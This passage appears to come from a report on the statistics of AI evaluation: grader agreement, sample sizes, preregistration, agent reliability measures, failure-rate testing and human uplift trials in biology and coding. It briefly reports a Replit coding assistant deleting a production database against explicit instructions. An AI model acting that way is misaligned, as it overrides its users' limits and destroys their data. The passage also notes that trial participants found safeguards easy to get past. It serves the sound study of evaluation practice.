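α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the two graders agreed on 90% of responses, alpha would be only about 0.11. On a five-point scale, alpha can also be calculated so that a one-point gap counts as less serious than a four-point gap. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from the graders and from error.

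Many researchers report neither. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field could be quite different.

As a warning about high-stakes grading, Caban cites three psychiatrists whose ICC was between 0.087 and 0.295. The figures come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented mental health prompts, without knowing which model had written each response. They rated eight qualities on five-point scales. The ICC was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" and highest for "active listening". Caban also quotes an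 alpha of −0.203, but that is for boundaries alone. Over all the ratings, alpha was 0.147 and the ICC was 0.269, which is still poor.

When rating boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention disorders.

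Caban concludes that the construct was too poorly defined to measure reliably. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists had different but defensible ideas of good care, which better measurement won't reconcile. Both explanations fit the boundaries ratings. A tester could replace that scale by asking whether the response said it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. Graders would probably agree on both of these factual questions, but somebody would still have to make a policy decision about whether a safe response needs the reminder that it came from an AI.

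Some evidence suggests that raters agree more on narrower questions. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters followed models' responses to a user's worsening delusions over a total of 449 days of simulated conversation. Their ICC was 0.84 for the day when a model first treated the problem as clinical and 0.92 for when it settled into the most advanced stage of recognition. Replacing people with AI judges is less promising. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four AI judges with human experts and found ICCs for absolute agreement of only 0.12 to 0.28 on safety and relevance.

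### Agreement thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias and other risks, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer can release a model or has complied with a rule. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff, who also treated 0.80 as the level for firm conclusions, while the 0.70 is Caban's own. Caban also proposes an ICC of 0.70 for checking simulated users against real ones, and admits that this number is "a round-number convention".

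Caban also warns that these thresholds could become "compliance checkboxes". A developer whose graders reach 0.62 can raise that figure by dropping the borderline responses, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. It can also use several AI judges from one company, which tend to agree with each other, or replace a difficult judgement with a crude rule. Caban's example is a grader that looks for the word "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France. The grader is perfectly consistent, but it marks "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct.

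Good graders can also fall below a threshold for alpha. In the delusions study, alpha was nominally negative for four models that stayed at the lowest stage of recognition, even though the raters agreed more about these models than about any others. The ratings had almost no variation, so very little disagreement was expected by chance, and a few stray ratings were enough to make alpha negative.

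In Caban's own survey, Caban and three AI raters agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha of 0.834), but their agreement on whether the paper had used it properly fell below the lowest threshold (alpha of 0.536). Caban therefore gave a range for the share of papers that misused or omitted these statistics, 61% to 84%, and based the argument on the simpler count of papers that reported no such statistic.

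A better rule than a bare pass mark would require developers to report alpha with its interval, the raw agreement and how often graders used each label. If alpha were below 0.80, a developer could not use the averaged score to justify a release until it had explained the disagreement and shown that the strictest grader's marks would lead to the same decision. The 0.80 threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would gain much less by manipulating alpha.

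### Planning for enough questions

Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For two models on the same questions, the number of questions needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With V = 1/9 and a difference of three points, Miller gets about 969 questions. In the example where the rival alone solved 30 questions and the first model alone solved 15, V is about 0.089 and the test needs roughly 780 questions. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 2,600. The test with 500 shared questions had only about a 61% chance of detecting a true lead of three points.

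A test with low statistical power favours a developer who hopes to find no effect. A result of "no significant increase in hacking ability" could mean that the ability hasn't changed, or that the test had too few tasks, say 40, to detect the increase. The Network advises evaluators to use power analysis where possible. A standard should require it for any claim of no difference, and should require the developer to state, before testing, the smallest increase the test could reliably detect. For a safety claim, the whole interval around the measured increase should lie below the largest acceptable increase.

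Comparisons over time have the same weakness. When a benchmark is revised, researchers link the old scores to the new ones using models that have taken both versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two such links, one based on six models and the other on seven. They gave an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if the new scale was stretched or compressed by about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take an estimated 23 to 31 models.

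### Many comparisons

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each comparison. The 22 models in NIST's study form 231 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would still appear to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Jafari and colleagues used it for their three pairs of psychiatrists, which lowered the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0167.

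With 231 pairs, the cut-off would be about 0.0002, so strict that testers would miss many real differences. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict methods. Holm's method still limits the chance of any false alarm but misses fewer real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The library applies either method to every pair, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they chose to show.

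These corrections suit a company that claims its model is the best, but they are riskier when the tester is looking for dangerous abilities. A developer that tests for 20 hazardous abilities and corrects for all 20 is more likely to miss a real increase in one of them. For hazards, a standard should also require the uncorrected results and treat a suspicious one as a reason to test again.

### Fixing the plan in advance

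Corrections only work if the tester reports how many analyses they tried. Changing the prompt, grader or statistical test until a result looks significant, then reporting only that version, is called "p-hacking". Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers commit to a plan before they collect data. The Network calls preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluator begins setting up the model.

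Preregistration gives weaker protection in AI research than in medicine, because anyone can run a released model in private, find a result they like and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The researchers tried this on tasks with no real effect to find, such as spotting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, 73.9% of the manipulated results on that task disappeared with the next model, as did 72.7% on a second task. The researchers then registered their own experiment, and six of seven manipulated results failed on the next model.

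Thomas and colleagues designed this approach for studies that use a model as a research tool. A developer testing its own new model can't switch to a later model instead. It could register the plan before training ends, or let an outside evaluator keep the final questions, so that there is still something the developer hasn't seen. It could also use a newly released AI grader for the final run.

A record of earlier attempts is just as useful. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts is often a legitimate part of designing a test, but readers need to know about it. Researchers also label each analysis as confirmatory, if it tests a hypothesis from the plan, or exploratory.

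*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also requires a developer to state, at minimum, which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. An auditor can easily check this, and it makes it much harder for a developer to call a model safe regardless of the score.

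### A precise score on the wrong construct

A developer could follow every rule here and still mislead people. With 10,000 unrelated questions, the margin around a score of 80% on BBQ would be only 0.8 points, but BBQ accuracy would still be a poor measure of social bias. Generalized accuracy would have the same problem, because it covers only more questions of the same kind.

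## Showing that a system fails rarely enough

A buyer can have a precise score on the right construct and still not know whether to rely on the system. NIST's risk management framework, AI 100-1, uses an ISO/IEC definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". An average score measures little of this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of every other kind of trustworthiness.

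Accuracy doesn't show whether a system's failures are predictable. Suppose two AI agents each handle 90% of an airline's requests correctly. One fails only on bookings that involve two airlines, while the other fails on one request in ten at random. The airline can send two-airline bookings to its staff and use the first agent for the rest, but it can't predict which requests the second agent will get wrong. Accuracy also treats all failures alike. In July 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to. A benchmark would count that as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

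Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its agent refunds the wrong amount in fewer than one in 1,000 requests from customers writing in English, with the current model and booking software.

### One success or eight in a row

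Requiring success every time gives a much lower score than counting any success. For an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

Researchers use pass@k for success in at least one of k attempts and pass^k for success in all k. An agent would need a success rate of about 99.4% per attempt to succeed eight times in a row 95% of the time.

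The 43% assumes that every request is equally risky. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen request eight times, the agent that fails only on two-airline bookings has a 90% chance of getting all eight right, while the agent that fails at random has a 43% chance. The first agent scores 90% on pass@8 and the second nearly 100%, so a company that looked only at pass@8 would choose the less dependable agent.

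The newsletter The Working Prototype reports in *build for reliability* that the best agents scored below 25% on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench when a task counted only if they succeeded in all eight runs. Current agents probably do better, because the figure appears to date from the benchmark's early results. The newsletter's complaint that companies report pass@k (success in at least one of k runs) but hardly ever pass^k (success in all k) still matters, because each customer gets only one conversation.

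A standard should require a measure that fits the claim. For a product that works unattended, the developer should report how often all k runs of a task succeed. For a dangerous ability, the developer should report how often at least one of k runs succeeds, because an attacker can usually try again.

### Twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents. The researchers surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking assess dangerous systems, and found the same four concerns in each. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

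| Dimension | Measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task, and compare this with the result |
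| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Have an AI judge read the logs for broken rules and rate how serious they are |

If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. The group's original formula gave zero to any task with both successes and failures, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* credits four readers with reporting the mistake. The corrected formula gives slightly high scores with so few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2.

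Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

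### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. The researchers also reworded each task five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time.

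Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, an agent with 25.7% accuracy was as reliable as one with 76.2%. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The agents handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could lower their accuracy considerably. They usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. In customer service, the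 most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The range from 0.69 to 0.87 overstates how far reliability gains lag behind accuracy gains. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and an agent can get a good part of it by failing in the same way every time. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall a new model removes. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 60.3% accuracy and 0.81 reliability, while *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.89. GPT-5.5 therefore removed almost half of the errors and about 40% of the unreliability, so reliability lagged only slightly. The stagnation on GAIA is better evidence for the group's conclusion. The study used one agent set-up per benchmark and predates the strongest models of late 2026.

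Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, they concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

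In its comment on the AI 800-2 draft, the group asked NIST to make much of the study's method standard practice. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the group wants several runs to be a basic requirement. It also wants evaluators to reword instructions, inject faults, record the agent's confidence, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Under its proposals, nobody could present a single run as proof of reliable ability, and developers would have to say whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its output but unacceptable otherwise.

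These requirements are sensible, and an auditor could check most of them from the logs. But the measures would not show that serious failures are rare, because that takes far more than five runs.

### Knowing when not to answer

A system that can't do a task can still behave reliably by saying so. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and declines, or passes the case to a person. Developers have to define "as required" to include these responses, or the system will score better by guessing.

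*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered partially. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that at the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

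The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in this rate. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort, so a developer should report the effort setting along with the rate.

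A model can have a low rate without being useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. One of the lowest rates on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is over half of the 21% it didn't get right, so it often guesses instead of declining, but its high accuracy leaves it fewer questions to guess on. Developers should report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers together.

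The right amount of guessing depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above:

w / (1 + w)

The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight (w = 1), so a model maximises it by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. For a tool that checks drug doses, a mistake might be 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, so the threshold would be 99%. A standard can't set one threshold for every use, but it can require developers to state their threshold and show that the system keeps to it.

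### The failure-free test

To show that failures are rare, the simplest method is to run many trials and require every one to succeed. If the system fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, the tester needs so many trials that a system failing at rate p would pass no more than 1 − C of the time:

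(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, n is 2,995 for a failure rate of one in 1,000 and close to 3/p for any small rate p. The last column below is based on ten-minute trials, run 100 at a time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials if one failure is allowed | Time without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
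| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion | 570 years |

Five clean runs, by contrast, rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

A system well within the limit can still fail the test. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, a system that averages one in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Allowing one failure makes this less likely but requires more trials, and the tester has to choose the rule in advance. A developer must also not keep retaking the test until the system passes. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten separate attempts.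 The evidence file should therefore list every attempt.

### How clean trials can mislead

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt are not. If the system either always or never fails on a given prompt, 30 clean runs of each of 100 prompts rule out only failure rates above 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Failures also tend to cluster in real use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that test cars in California left self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo, and three times for Pony AI, so the margins of error should be about 1.4 and 1.7 times as wide as the simple calculation gives.

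The trials must also resemble real use. If 5% of customers write in a language that the test left out, the system could get a perfect result and still fail every one of them. For a brake controller, engineers can list the demands it will face and how often each will occur. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do this for agents, which may encounter any website, tool or instruction. People also disagree about when an agent has failed, for instance if it gets the right result in an unsafe way. The group therefore offers its measures as a working substitute for the classical definition of reliability. A developer can get closer to the classical definition by restricting the agent to a few kinds of job and sampling the trials from real requests.

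Even in a realistic test, the grader has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them, 2,995 trials with no detected failures rule out only failure rates of one in 500 or higher.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Pan and colleagues say that when a prompt, tool, model or workflow changes, the developer must document the change and retest whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. A developer that updates its product weekly cannot fully repeat a seven-month test after every update. It needs to justify applying old results to the new version, and to monitor the system after release to check that justification.

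A low failure rate doesn't mean a system can withstand deliberate attack, because the rate is an average over ordinary inputs. An attacker who finds the one prompt in a million that causes a failure can use it repeatedly.

### Failure rates that no test can establish

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In aviation, the target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula above, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure to show this, or around 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Testing 10,000 aircraft at once would still take 34 years.

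Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low for software. They found that the problem remains with statistical models that project future reliability from faults already found and fixed, and with systems that run several separately written versions of a program. Both approaches rest on assumptions that would take an impractical amount of testing to confirm.

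In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person who began with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run without failure for a time t. The probability that it survives a further time x is roughly:

t / (t + x)

When x equals t, this is one half, so after 3,000 clean jobs there is only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean. To be confident about a much longer period, a person must have had strong reasons to trust the program before the test.

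Both papers are about software that behaves far more predictably than a language model, so the limits they describe should apply at least as strongly to AI. Testing can still show a failure rate of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for many AI products, and the table suggests that a developer with enough computing power could do this in days. But nobody could meet a standard that required testing alone to prove a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion uses.

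### Driverless cars

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

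Waymo has now driven almost that first distance with paying passengers. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count. At the rate RAND used, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 200 injuries over that distance.

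The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even having no deaths over that distance would fall just short of RAND's 95% standard. Waymo also did the analysis itself, and it combined data from years of driving with different software.

The crash figures leave out other kinds of failure too. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. If so, these failures would not appear in its injury statistics, but they would count under a definition of failure that included disobeying a road closure.

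Waymo gathered most of this evidence by operating its service, so the public shared the risk before the evidence was complete. That can be reasonable when a company starts with a few cars on easy streets and expands as it gathers more evidence. It is harder to justify for an AI system that millions of people start using on the same day.

### Other grounds for confidence

Developers who can't run enough trials can add other evidence, most obviously the record of earlier versions. Suppose the previous model completed 2,000 trials without failure. If those trials counted in full, the new model would need only 995 more to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. If a reviewer gave them half weight because the model had changed, the new model would need 1,995. The discount is a matter of judgement, so the developer should state and justify it. This approach helps little for extremely low failure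 rates, since the earlier record would also have to be enormous.

Harder tests can make each trial more informative. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running more task cycles, corrupting the inputs, and making conditions worse, for example by breaking tools. Suppose tools fail in 1% of real jobs. If the system passes 299 trials with broken tools, the developer can claim that it fails in fewer than 1% of those jobs, so these failures add less than one in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. The developer still needs separate evidence for the other 99% of jobs, and the calculation works only if the developer knows how often tools really fail.

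Redundancy means having a second component catch the failures of the first. If an agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong and a checker misses one mistake in 1,000, only one refund in a million should be wrong and go uncaught. That is true only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. If the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding in 5% of those mistakes, the rate rises to about one refund in 20,000, which is fifty times as high. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. A simple program that compares each refund with the original payment would probably be a better checker than a second copy of the agent.

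A developer can also restrict what the system does, which reduces the number of failures and the damage from each. Waymo's cars, for example, kept driving on city streets after the freeway ban. A developer can limit an agent to reversible actions, or require it to ask a person before it deletes anything. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability requirements to rise with the system's autonomy, which would give developers a fair choice between supplying more evidence and giving the agent less freedom. But the restriction has to hold in practice, and a person who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

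Formal proof offers certainty about small parts of a system. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will always follow a refund policy. But engineers can place a short program between the agent and the payment system to reject any refund above $500 that a supervisor hasn't approved. They can then prove that the program does this for every possible request. Pan and colleagues recommend putting such checks where the agent cannot disable or alter them. The protection depends on the agent having no other route to the payment system and on the $500 rule being the right one. The check doesn't stop the agent from paying $400 to the wrong customer, so the developer still needs trials for the smaller refunds.

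## Trials with human participants

Thousands of runs can show how rarely an AI system fails, but not what people accomplish with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave eight sets of computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the models' own scores would have overstated what these people could do with their help. Such scores can also understate what people can do, because a persistent user can compare several models and ask follow-up questions.

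The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers choose at random who gets the model, so the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. According to J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, researchers affiliated with that poverty research centre have run more than 1,100 randomised trials in over 90 countries.

### The steps of an uplift trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

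The researchers recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, mostly undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the draw.

The trial measured uplift relative to a control group that could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked this group's access to AI tools on both the devices and the network. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured the help available to someone who had got past those filters. Getting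 past them may not be difficult, since 89.6% of participants in the computer-based study, which left safeguards in place, reported little trouble getting sensitive information.

The participants worked on five laboratory tasks that represented the process of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success on all three core tasks, as measured by laboratory instruments.

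Participants inevitably know whether they are using a language model, but the researchers could hide this from the people judging the results. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups.

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A much shorter trial could have missed help that matters only after several failed attempts. In the main analysis, the researchers kept everyone in their assigned group and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison, for example if frustrated people were more likely to quit when they had no model to ask.

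### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference doesn't show whether the models helped, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The result would therefore not have met a developer's acceptance criterion that "the model no more than doubles a novice's chance of success".

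Some other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is weaker because access to a model may have affected who kept coming. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. Across all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

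The uplift was much larger in the computer-based biology study than in the laboratory one, although the models were similar. One likely reason is that the laboratory work took skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues also suspect that novices couldn't recognise bad advice. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and people who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. The laboratory result is more relevant to claims about what novices can physically make, while the computer study is better evidence about planning and troubleshooting.

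### How many people a trial needs

For two separate groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With the same 5% false alarm rate and 80% power as before, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 people per group. Dropouts increase the number needed. If 16% of each group dropped out, as in the laboratory trial, and were counted as failures, the rates in the first example would fall to 16.8% and 25.2%, and the trial would need about 365 people per group.

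Hong and colleagues did such a calculation beforehand, expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. About 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that large. But the tasks proved much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. With a control success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling of the rate itself with 80% power would have taken roughly 320 people per group.

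Safety claims can require even larger trials. The earlier claim about novice hackers, for example, requires that the chatbot raise their success rate by less than five percentage points. If 5% succeed without the chatbot and it makes no difference, a trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase falls below that limit. If the chatbot adds two points, which the claim allows, the trial needs about 980 per group. A developer whose model meets its safety criterion could easily fail to prove it with a trial of ordinary size.

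### Trials of software developers

Researchers can learn more from a few participants by randomising tasks instead of people. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers affected the results less.

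Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This error is a good reason for a standard not to accept user surveys as proof of a benefit.

A later METR study, with newer tools, suggested that AI sped developers up rather than slowing them down. In February 2026, METR estimated that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, perhaps by much more than it measured. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or withheld certain tasks. Randomisation can't correct for developers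 and tasks left out of the study, and METR is changing its design.

Given the new figures, "19% slower" is out of date as a general claim about AI coding tools, though the first trial may still have been right about the tools of early 2025.

### Outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers can sometimes measure the outcome people ultimately care about. A trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

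Finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed or that grow quickly. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even 106,000 women are too few to reliably detect a difference of that size. If about 1.8 women in 1,000 develop such a cancer, a trial would need more than half a million women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% drop.

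The trial was designed to test only whether reading with AI was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Doctors call this a non-inferiority trial, and the same design also suits a developer's claim that a model adds no more than a stated amount of risk. The developer has to justify the margin before the trial, since almost any model would pass with a generous one.

### What goes wrong in practice

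For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They sorted the difficulties into nine problems, organized by the same evaluation stages as RAND's earlier guidance, and collected possible remedies.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The task covers one route to harm | Finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out the others | Shared libraries of tasks, with several measures of success |
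| The comparison is unclear | Uplift depends on what the control group can use | Agreed control conditions for common settings |
| The right people are hard to recruit | Students stand in for attackers or expensive professionals | Study real users during a phased product launch |
| Skill with AI varies | Practised users may get far more help than beginners | Train everyone, or balance the groups by skill |
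| The model changes during the study | Early and late participants get different help | Fixed, labelled versions for the whole study |
| The control group uses AI or copies the other group | The measured difference shrinks | Separate the groups, block AI sites, let people admit violations without penalty |
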